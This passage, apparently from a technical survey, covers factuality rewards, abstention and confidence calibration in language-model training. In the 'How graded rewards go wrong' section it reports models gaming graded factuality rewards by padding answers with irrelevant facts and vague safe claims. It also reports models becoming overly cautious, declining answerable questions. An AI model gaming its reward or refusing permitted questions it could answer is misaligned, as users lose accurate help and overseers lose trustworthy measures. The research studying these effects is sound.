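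Sampling also makes the trained model depart from the filtered model, because GRPO cannot directly reinforce an answer that it has not sampled. An answer with a probability of 0.1 is missing from 43% of groups of eight. The network may also be unable to represent the filtered model exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues that, in this case, a small β pushes training towards a few valid answers, because the network can reach a high reward by producing only those.

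A stronger penalty can preserve a model's variety on one task but hurt its success rate on another. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested several strengths on a model with half a billion weights. At β = 0.3, the model kept nearly all of its original variety on a planning task called PantryPlan and solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On another task, MathIR, the same penalty cut the share of problems solved within eight attempts to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that replayed correct solutions from earlier in training.

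*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with an unreliable checker and finds that, without a KL penalty, the share of bad answers tends towards zero or one, depending on the checker's quality. With a penalty, the share settles in between, but it can still be close to one if the checker is poor and the penalty is weak.

### Binary RAR

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested an all-or-nothing reward called Binary RAR, short for binary retrieval-augmented reward. They applied it to Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, two reasoning models that had already completed their post-training. The procedure was as follows:

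1. Select real user requests that call for factual answers, and save up to ten web pages for each.
2. Have the model write eight answers to each request.
3. Find the passages in the saved pages that are most relevant to each answer.
4. Have a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compare the whole answer with these passages. The answer earns 0 if anything in it contradicts them, and 1 otherwise.

Neither leaving something out nor making a claim that the passages do not mention counts as an error. The main results for Qwen3-8B are below. The long-form error rate is the share of unsupported claims in biographies and similar texts. The short-form rate is the share of wrong answers on PopQA, which asks about people, places and other entities, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length.

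| Training | Long-form errors | Short-form errors | AlpacaEval | PopQA accuracy when forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 20.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the most factual answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 20.4% |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 18.6% |
| Graded VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 19.6% |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 20.6% |

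On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore made about 16 fewer incorrect claims per biography, though it might have replaced some correct claims with others.

Forced-answer accuracy stayed about the same on both PopQA and GPQA (48.2% before and 48.8% after), which is good evidence that training did not cause a large loss of parametric knowledge. But when the model was free to abstain, it declined 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions, including some it could have answered correctly. The published figures imply that its correct answers fell from 20.4% to about 18.0% of all PopQA questions, and from 48.8% to about 44.2% of GPQA questions. Wrong answers on PopQA fell much more, from 71.2% to 26.8%.

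Most of these abstentions were well chosen. On PopQA, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 22.3% before training to 40.2% afterwards, and on GPQA the increase was from 49.4% to 60.9%. If the forced answers are a fair guide, the model would have got only about one in twenty of the declined PopQA questions right.

A model could get a perfect score by declining every question, because "I don't know" contradicts no passage and so always gets a reward of 1, while an attempted answer may get 0. The KL penalty prevents this. Suppose the original model answers one question correctly 90% of the time and abstains 1% of the time. The filtered model would answer it correctly 99% of the time. If the original model answers another question correctly 2% of the time and abstains 5% of the time, the filtered model would abstain 71% of the time. Abstention therefore increases mainly on questions the original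 model usually got wrong, provided it sometimes abstained on them.

Under the ideal solution, training never makes a correct answer less likely, because no other answer gets a higher reward. The drop in correct answers on PopQA and GPQA therefore suggests that training made the model somewhat too cautious, though the test questions also differed from the training requests.

A strict reward also favours short answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims has a 60% chance of passing and one with thirty has only a 21% chance. When Chen, Asai and colleagues varied the KL penalty, a β of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, while 0.003 prevented this. They still used 0.001 for their main 8B model, so the right value probably depends on the model. They also stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than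 10%, so the nearly unchanged AlpacaEval score is partly a result of when they stopped.

### How graded rewards go wrong

The VeriScore reward gives an answer partial credit based on the share of its claims that web pages support. Training Qwen3-8B with this reward greatly reduced errors, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The model raised its reward by adding irrelevant facts and by replacing specific details with general statements that were almost certain to be true.

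Chen, Asai and colleagues tested three variants to find out why Binary RAR avoided this. VeriScore was still sensitive to writing style when they converted it to a pass-or-fail grade with a threshold of 0.5. Penalising only contradicted claims, while keeping a graded score, encouraged less relevant answers. When the whole answer was rated from 0 to 10, the model could raise its score by writing in styles that the checker rated more highly. They concluded that the reward needs to be binary and based on the answer as a whole.

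A graded reward can work if it also measures relevance. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the reward

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

where T is the number of claims and F the number of supported ones. The first term measures precision, the second detail and the third relevance. They first fine-tuned the model on its own most accurate answers, then varied the weights in reinforcement learning. The results are averages over six sets of questions, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original's.

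| Reward | Claim precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

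The reward for precision and detail produced the best factuality scores, but its answers were the least popular. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying he was an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. A checker that tested only whether the claims were correct would have given this answer a high score.

When the reward combined precision and relevance, the model made about half as many unsupported claims as before and 23% more supported ones. Since it had no search tool, it must have drawn the additional facts from its weights or worked them out. Binary RAR, by contrast, left the number of correct claims in biographies about the same, so the design of the reward may affect how much of its knowledge a model states. DPO reached nearly the same precision (67.8%), but its win rate was only 37.8%.

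Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used one checking model for training and another for evaluation, so the gains are less likely to have come from exploiting one checker. But both checkers followed the VeriScore procedure, and no humans verified the results.

### When reinforcement learning increases hallucination

Reinforcement learning can also make a model less factual if it rewards something other than accuracy. When Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded general quality, as rated by a language model, the error rate in long-form answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. The rating model gave higher scores to detailed answers, and correcting a factual error in one example raised its score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

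Reasoning models may have a similar problem, because their reinforcement learning has concentrated on mathematics and code. In tests by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had a claim precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. QwQ-32B scored 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. QwQ-32B made more correct claims than its counterpart, but DeepSeek-R1 made fewer. The models in each pair differ in more than reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not identify the cause of the lower precision.

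Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) provide more direct evidence in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models on competition mathematics, rewarding only correct solutions, and then tested them on questions with no answer. For example, they removed the speaking time from a problem about the length of a speech. After training, every model refused much less often than before, at rates between 0 and 16%. Every training problem had a solution, so the models were never rewarded for refusing.

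Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding "I don't know" for those, largely reversed the effect in the three larger models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from refusing 9% of unanswerable factual questions to refusing 99%, although the training had covered only mathematics. Its accuracy on solvable problems fell slightly, for example from 90% to 85% on a set of school-level problems. All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the model may also have started refusing factual questions it could answer.

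The same problem can occur when the training questions are factual. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) compared two rewards for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two-level reward gave 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, while the three-level reward gave 0 for an abstention. On four sets of questions without retrieved documents, the original model was correct on 32.1% and wrong on 53.1%. After training with the two-level reward, the model never abstained, and it was correct on 36.7% and wrong on 63.3%. With the three-level reward, it was correct on 31.0% and wrong on 20.5%.

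The reward for abstaining determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, the break-even confidence is (1 + a)/2, where a is the reward for abstaining. Wei and colleagues tried three values of a. They tested the model with retrieved documents on the questions from CRAG, the benchmark they also used for training.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
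|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for "I don't know" from −0.5 to 0 removed many errors and lost almost no correct answers, but raising it further to 0.5 lost more correct answers than it prevented errors. The zero reward matches Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with t set to 0.5. Training with this three-level reward also generalised better than R-Tuning, which is supervised training on "I don't know". On school mathematics, the R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of problems, while the other model declined 2.7% and solved slightly more than the original.

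### Newer methods

*Only Say What You Know* reran both reinforcement learning methods on new training questions in 2026 and found much smaller gains than originally reported. Binary RAR raised Qwen3-8B's average claim precision from 60.2% to 62.7%, and the VeriScore reward left it at 60.3%. On biographies, precision under Binary RAR fell slightly, from 30.7% to 29.6%, whereas the original study had reported a large improvement. With Llama-3.1-8B, neither reward changed average precision much, but both increased recall, from 67.7% to about 81%. The researchers who did the rerun were promoting a different method and may have tuned the older ones less carefully. Still, the results suggest that the effect of these rewards depends heavily on the model and the training questions.

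The new method separates what a model considers from what it states in its answer. A checker labels each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 rewrites the final answer to use only the reliable ones. The model then learns to produce both the labels and the shorter answer through supervised fine-tuning, without a reward. Qwen3-8B's precision rose to 70.8%, while its recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%. A smaller model can also learn from a larger one's predictions. For Qwen3-8B, this brought recall back up to 76.8%, with precision at 69.7%.

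The final answers were 63% shorter, but the reasoning was only 12% shorter. The model still recalled most of the material and then left much of it out. The answers became longer again when the researchers changed unreliable labels to reliable ones, so the labels influence what the model includes. A user who reads only the final answer would underestimate how much the model can recall.

Other recent methods give more precise feedback. *FARCA* (2026) assigns credit to particular parts of an answer and accounts for how reliable each check is. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, groups claims that mean the same thing so repetition does not distort the factuality score. It also adjusts the hallucination penalty according to how well the answer performs the medical task.

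Speed matters too, because a checker may need to examine thousands of answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces web searches during training with checklists and reward models prepared in advance. Its checks took 57 seconds when run one step at a time, compared with 198 for FActScore and 235 for VeriScore. The preparation took about 20 hours, but developers can reuse the results. A checklist can also reward a model for covering important facts, though someone has to decide which facts belong on it.

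### Whose sources define the truth?

A factuality reward measures agreement with the checker's sources. For Binary RAR, Chen, Asai and colleagues started with requests people had sent to OpenAI models. They searched Google with the models' replies to find web pages to use as sources, and dropped any request with fewer than three usable pages. The sources therefore depended on Google's ranking, OpenAI's models and which subjects the web covers well.

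If these sources are wrong, training can suppress a true answer. Suppose the festival model starts by giving the false year 1901 with probability 0.7, the true year 1910 with probability 0.2 and no year with probability 0.1. The checker finds only pages with the year 1901, so it rewards every answer except 1910. With β at 0.5, the ideal solution raises 1901 to 0.85 and lowers 1910 to 0.03. The twenty accurate passages are still in the training data, but users would almost never see the true year. If the checker had found pages with the true year, 1910 would have risen to 0.51 and 1901 would have fallen to 0.24.

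When the sources disagree, Binary RAR may reject both years, since each contradicts one of the pages. The safest response would then be to abstain or to say that the festival began in the early twentieth century. An answer that reported the disagreement would be more informative, but its reward would depend on how the checker interpreted it.

The two kinds of reward treat missing evidence differently. VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if the search finds no evidence for it. Suppose a model makes ten true claims, and the search supports all but one, which the model learned from a local newsletter that is not on the web. Its precision is 90%, and it could reach 100% by leaving that claim out. Over many such questions, training would favour facts that are easy to look up, which threatens content fidelity for obscure facts. Binary RAR would accept the claim from the newsletter, but it would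 also accept an invented claim that no page contradicts, so it offers little protection against hallucinations about obscure subjects.

Some systems restrict the sources on purpose. In *MARCH* (2026), a model answers from retrieved documents, a second component extracts the claims, and a third checks them against the documents. Any mismatch penalizes the whole response. This suits a company that wants answers based on its own manuals, but it would also penalize a true fact from the model's training data if that fact conflicted with the documents.

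Human reference answers can be unreliable too. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) used rewards for individual claims to train customer-support agents that could search a company knowledge base. In early runs, the agents almost stopped searching it. The researchers then added a bonus of 0.2pq, where p is the precision of the answer and q is the share of relevant sections the agent retrieved. This increased retrieval and modestly reduced hallucination, but a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.2 raised the hallucination rate to 30.7%.

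The forced-answer results for Binary RAR suggest that a model keeps most of its knowledge through this kind of training, but they are averages over questions with accepted answers. Researchers could test what happens to facts that the checker's sources contradict or omit by selecting such facts from the training data and asking the model for them before and after the factuality training.

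## Does post-training make a model's confidence less reliable?

To decline the right questions, a model needs a good estimate of its own chance of being correct. Confidence calibration measures how good these estimates are. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration to the data, by contrast, is about whether a model produces statements as often as they occur in the data.

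Post-training usually makes a model's confidence less reliable, especially when it rewards only correctness. The size of the effect depends on how researchers measure confidence. Further training can restore much of the lost reliability, but it does not restore the original distribution of answers.

### Measuring confidence

The standard measures need only a confidence score for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, set out the most common ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

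ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × | accuracy of group − average confidence of group |

The Brier score is the average of (q − o)², where q is the confidence in an answer and o is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A third measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the table, four models each answer ten questions and get six right.

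| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| C | 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| D | 100% on the six right answers, 90% on the four wrong ones | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1 |

Model B has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help a user choose which answers to trust. Model C is more useful, but only the Brier score and AUROC reflect this. Model D has the worst ECE of the four, yet a developer who withheld every answer below 95% confidence would remove all its errors. ECE also depends on where researchers draw the boundaries between groups, so some studies use a smoothed version.

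Researchers can measure a model's confidence in several ways. Token probabilities are easy to read when the answer is a single token, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test, but a longer answer's probability is spread over many wordings. Researchers can also ask a question repeatedly and take the share of answers that agree in meaning, or ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. Ordinary users see only the stated confidence. These measures may disagree. A model that gives 1901 as the festival's founding year in 70 of 100 attempts has a confidence of 70% by agreement, but might still write that it is 95% sure.

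### Calibration as a by-product of pretraining

Pretraining does not explicitly train a model to report its confidence, but it can still produce calibrated answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They group answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and define confidence as the total probability the model gives to answers with the most common meaning. They estimate this probability by asking the model each question many times.

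Consider all the questions on which a model's most common answer has a probability of 70%, and suppose that this answer is right on only 60% of them. Multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by a factor e^τ, then rescale so that all probabilities sum to one. At τ = 0, the average cross-entropy loss on these questions changes with τ at the rate

confidence − accuracy = 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1

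so a slightly negative τ lowers the loss. Reducing the answer's share to 60% would save about 0.023 per question. No adjustment of this kind can lower the loss once confidence equals accuracy at every level, and Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent. Kalai and colleagues used a similar argument to explain why pretraining should keep their calibration gap small.

In this proof, an answer is correct if it matches the answer in the data. If most sources make the same false claim, as they do about the festival, a model can satisfy the theorem and still be confidently wrong about the world.

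Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn, which is plausible but unproven. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely overall, it must adjust the probabilities for its first token, before it has settled on a wording. To do this, it needs an internal estimate of which answer it will give. Their paper shows that a small addition to the network could make the adjustment if such estimates were available throughout the answer.

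This theory predicts that base models are calibrated when they answer directly. Calibration may fail after reinforcement learning or DPO, because these methods do not minimise cross-entropy. It may also fail when a model reasons step by step, since the model often cannot predict its final answer before working it out.

More than 650 tests on four families of models, with half a billion to about 70 billion weights, gave largely consistent results. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the questions came from two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all base models, including those with under a billion weights, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models post-trained to follow instructions were often overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better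 calibrated than one that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO).

Reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. On school-level problems, their most common final answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts reached a different one. To test the proposed mechanism, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone. Models whose add-ons predicted this accurately tended to be well calibrated.

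### Base models and chat models compared

The evidence Kalai and Vempala cite for GPT-4's loss of calibration comes from plots in OpenAI's 2023 technical report. Few developers have published such plots since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. Most of the recent evidence therefore comes from open models.

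*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Average ECE, based on token probabilities, was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the tuned models with the same plain prompt. It rose to 0.22 when the tuned models used their chat template, the format that divides a conversation into user and assistant turns. Accuracy rose by about five percentage points in total. The increase in ECE ranged from 0.05 in Llama 3.1 70B to 0.36 in Gemma 3 4B.

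The researchers then placed each answer option either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn, and asked the model how likely the option was to be correct. Models were more confident in the same option when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when confidence came from the probability of the word "true", 18 when models stated a percentage, and 27 when they chose a phrase such as "very high".

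Moving an answer into the user's turn before asking about it therefore improves calibration without any training. However, three of the four options for each question are wrong, so lowering confidence in every answer will tend to improve these scores. The lower ECE does not show that models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

*SupportCal* (2026) found that base models were also generally better calibrated than their post-trained versions on medical exam questions. It uses the base model as a reference to rescale the post-trained model's confidence. This can be done without knowing the correct answers, but it requires access to the base model.

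### Rewarding only correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the standard way to train reasoning models, gives 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Like benchmarks that score only accuracy, it encourages guessing, and it does not reward a model for keeping its confidence in line with its accuracy.

Such training can raise accuracy while worsening calibration. For example, a model might answer each of ten questions one way 60% of the time and another way 40% of the time. The more common answer is right on six questions, and the other is right on the remaining four. Measured by agreement, the model's confidence is 60%, which matches the accuracy of its more common answer. A single attempt is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If training then makes the model always give its more common answer, without teaching it any new facts,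 a single attempt is right 60% of the time, but agreement rises to 100% and ECE rises from 0 to 0.4.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, observed a similar rise in confidence when they used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model rather than a base model, on mathematics. On a set of competition problems, its mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its confidence varied much less between answers. The following results are averages over five mathematics tests. Overconfidence error, the researchers' own measure, counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy.

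| Measure | Token probabilities, before | Token probabilities, after | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| Overconfidence error | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues emphasise that overconfidence error rose from 0.312 to 0.362, but ordinary ECE fell. Confidence was already near its ceiling, so the gain in accuracy narrowed the average gap between the two. The reported overconfidence error exceeds ECE, which the published formula doesn't allow, so the researchers probably averaged it over the overconfident answers alone. The clearest damage is the fall in AUROC for both signals. After training, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

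Ma and colleagues argue that confidence rises because the reward is highest when a model puts all its probability on one correct response. Any mixture of correct responses would get the same reward, so a model doesn't have to settle on one to maximize it. However, Sinha and colleagues showed that training in small steps can still favour whichever response was already common.

Supervised fine-tuning improved calibration more than GRPO did in a study of decisions with a fixed set of options. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on 500 examples per task. On commonsense multiple-choice questions, the 8B model began with 80.5% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.17. Supervised fine-tuning changed these to 81.3% and 0.06, while GRPO changed them to 83.8% and 0.15. The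 pattern was similar when the models judged whether a prompt was safe.

The fine-tuned models answered immediately, whereas the GRPO models reasoned first, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. Yaldiz and colleagues think the reasoning is part of the problem because it already states the decision, which the final token then repeats with a probability near 1. This leaves reinforcement learning with no well-calibrated responses to reward. Their remedy adjusts the probability of the decision token directly, which lowered ECE by up to 0.09 and kept accuracy about the same.

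### Rewards that favour honest confidence

Developers can instead reward the confidence itself. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts that gives the best expected result to a forecaster who states the true probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q after each answer, and use the reward

o − (q − o)²

where o is again 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards accuracy and the second is the Brier penalty. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

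p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so honest confidence is optimal. With p = 0.6, the average score is 0.36 for a stated confidence of 60%, 0.27 for 90% and 0.20 for 100%. An honest model's average score is p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. A penalty equal to the plain distance between q and o would encourage exaggeration, because the average penalty would be 0.48 for a stated confidence of 60% but only 0.40 for 100%.

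The balance between the reward for correctness and the Brier penalty matters. With the penalty alone, a model that reports its true chance of being right, p, earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is as high for an answer that is certainly wrong as for one that is certainly right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a Qwen2.5 model with three billion weights. The model solved 95% of the easiest problems in one mathematics set when trained with the reward for correctness alone, but less than 0.1% when trained with the Brier penalty alone.

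Doubling the Brier penalty causes a subtler failure. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model honestly reports that confidence, the expected reward becomes 2p² − p. This is negative when p is below one half, so the model would do better to give a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence. On the hardest group of questions with some of the source text removed, accuracy was 21.0% under the correctness reward, 20.3% under the reward with equal weights, and 9.6% under the doubled penalty, where the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

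Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack information, then tested it on six other datasets. In every row of the table except the third, the model states its own confidence. In the third row, a second model estimates it.

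| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The base model's high ECE does not contradict the theory of semantic calibration, because that theory concerns agreement among repeated answers. A base model may be well calibrated by that measure and still be poor at stating its confidence as a number. The correctness reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose sharply, but raised it on the other tasks, where accuracy hardly changed.

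Adding the Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and reduced accuracy by less than one point. On other tasks, about half of the error remained, and the model could still assign high confidence to several contradictory answers. Most of the improvement came from the reward. The correctness-trained model, when only prompted to analyse its uncertainty, had an expected calibration error of 0.34 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.09 for the Brier-trained model without such analysis.

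### From abstention thresholds to a single confidence

Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, which deducts t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, leads to the same reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to train a model with a randomly chosen threshold t in each prompt. This failed because the model abstained about as often at every threshold, and too often even when there was no penalty for mistakes.

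They then had the model state a confidence q and counted it as abstaining whenever q was below t. To keep the penalties bounded, they rescaled the scores to 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a mistake and 2t − 1 for an abstention, which leaves the break-even confidence at t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is exactly the reward Damani and colleagues used. Users can choose any threshold afterwards, and the system withholds answers whose confidence is below it.

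Wu and colleagues trained a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model on mathematics. On 100 very hard problems, its smoothed calibration error was 0.63 before training, 0.56 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.18 with the new reward. Accuracy was 29.1%, 36.1% and 39.5% respectively, so improving calibration did not appear to reduce accuracy in this case.

The skill partly transferred to factual questions, although the model had trained only on mathematics. On SimpleQA, calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46 and AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. The model's accuracy was 5.8%, so an error of 0.46 suggests that it was still about 50% confident on average. A model that stated 6% confidence every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated. The rise in AUROC is better evidence of transfer, because a uniform drop in confidence would not have produced it.

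Some reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network to predict the reward, and the same study also tested this prediction as a confidence score. Its calibration error was only 0.06 on the hard mathematics problems but 0.67 on SimpleQA, so it transferred poorly to factual questions.

Wu and colleagues also taught the model to give a confidence for each step of a solution, though only the final answer had a label. They tried multiplying the step confidences to get a confidence for the whole solution. But ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%, so a model could be well calibrated on whole solutions while being overconfident in every step. Using the lowest step confidence instead worked better and reduced the calibration error for individual steps from 0.46 to 0.26.

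### Separating reasoning from confidence

Ma and colleagues found that the combined reward lowered accuracy in practice, although in theory it should not. On one set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B solved 40.0% after ordinary GRPO and 32.8% after training with the reward from Damani and colleagues. On a set of programming problems, the figures were 32.0% and 26.7%. The theorem describes the best possible model, whereas training changes shared weights in small, noisy steps. If a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident when it is right, a step that raises accuracy also tends to raise confidence, even though better calibration requires lowering it.

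Their alternative, DCPO, scores the parts of a response separately. It rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and the stated-confidence tokens only for calibration. The confidence target combines whether this particular answer was right with the share of the model's eight attempts at the problem that were right. That share is less noisy than a single success or failure, but it is the same for every attempt at a problem, good or bad.

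Across the five mathematics tests, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128. The combined reward reached 56.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.139, and ordinary GRPO reached 60.4% accuracy. Removing the separation from DCPO lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258. These results come from researchers promoting their own method. Damani and colleagues reported small accuracy losses, which suggests that the conflict between accuracy and calibration depends on the task and the model.

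Later methods change where the confidence comes from. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces confidence written as text with a numerical output that gradient descent can train directly, which avoids the noise added by sampling. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration on mathematics and code than the alternatives tested.

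### Calibrated confidence without the original distribution

A model can regain its confidence calibration and remain far from its training data, because confidence is a single number about whether an answer is correct. For example, suppose the training data divide 70/20/10 among three answers on each of a hundred questions, and the most common answer is right on 70 questions, the next on 20 and the last on 10. A base model that reproduces these shares is calibrated by agreement, because the share of its samples that give an answer matches how often that answer is right. After training for correctness, it gives the most common answer every time. Calibration training then teaches it to add that it is 70% sure. Its stated confidence is now perfectly calibrated, but its answers are a total variation distance of 0.3 from the data. Users no longer see the other two answers, and they can't tell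 from the 70% whether the remaining 30% belonged to one other answer or to many.

The calibration reward also discourages the model from returning to the original shares. If the model reports its confidence honestly, the most common answer gets an average reward of 0.7² = 0.49, while the other two get 0.04 and 0.01. Sampling all three in proportion to the data would average about 0.35, so the model would get a higher reward by always giving the most common answer.

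Developers can also correct confidence without changing the model. *BAS* (2026) used isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy on questions with known answers. On SimpleQA, this cut ECE from 60–90% to a few per cent. The model's answers didn't change, so their distribution was no closer to the training data. The correction also depends on future questions resembling those used to fit the curve.

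*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration and variety together on medical cases with several plausible diagnoses. Adding the Brier penalty to training for correctness reduced ECE from 0.34 to 0.02. But when the model answered each case three times, the share of distinct diagnoses fell from 0.62 to 0.50. Variety rose slightly on two other tasks, HotpotQA and programming.

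Another option is to train on the distribution of answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) bases the reward on whether an answer is correct and how well it agrees with the model's other attempts, but neither measures frequencies in the training data. Puri and colleagues instead trained a model to list three different diagnoses in one response, with a confidence for each. The average share of correct diagnoses among the three rose from 0.65 to 0.77, although the first diagnosis was right less often (43% of the time, compared with 55%). Listing several diagnoses makes alternatives visible again, but each confidence estimates whether a diagnosis is correct, and a diagnosis that is common in the training data can be unlikely for a particular patient.

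## When retrieved text contradicts what the model learned, which does it follow?

Unlike fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) leaves a model's weights alone. The text that it adds to the prompt changes the probability of each possible answer for as long as the text is there. If a model predicted its training data perfectly, the effect of a passage d on two competing answers A and B to a question q would follow from Bayes' rule:

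P(A | q, d) / P(B | q, d) = [P(A | q) / P(B | q)] × [P(d | q, A) / P(d | q, B)]

The first ratio is the odds of A against B without the passage. The second compares how often such a passage accompanies each answer in the data. The festival model gives the false year 1901 a probability of 0.7 and the true year 1910 a probability of 0.2, so the odds favour 1901 by 3.5 to 1. Suppose a page giving 1910 is 20 times as likely to accompany the answer 1910 as the answer 1901. With this page in the prompt, 1910 becomes about 5.7 times as likely as 1901. But if the odds had started at 1,000 to 1 for 1901, they would still favour it by 50 to 1 with the same page.

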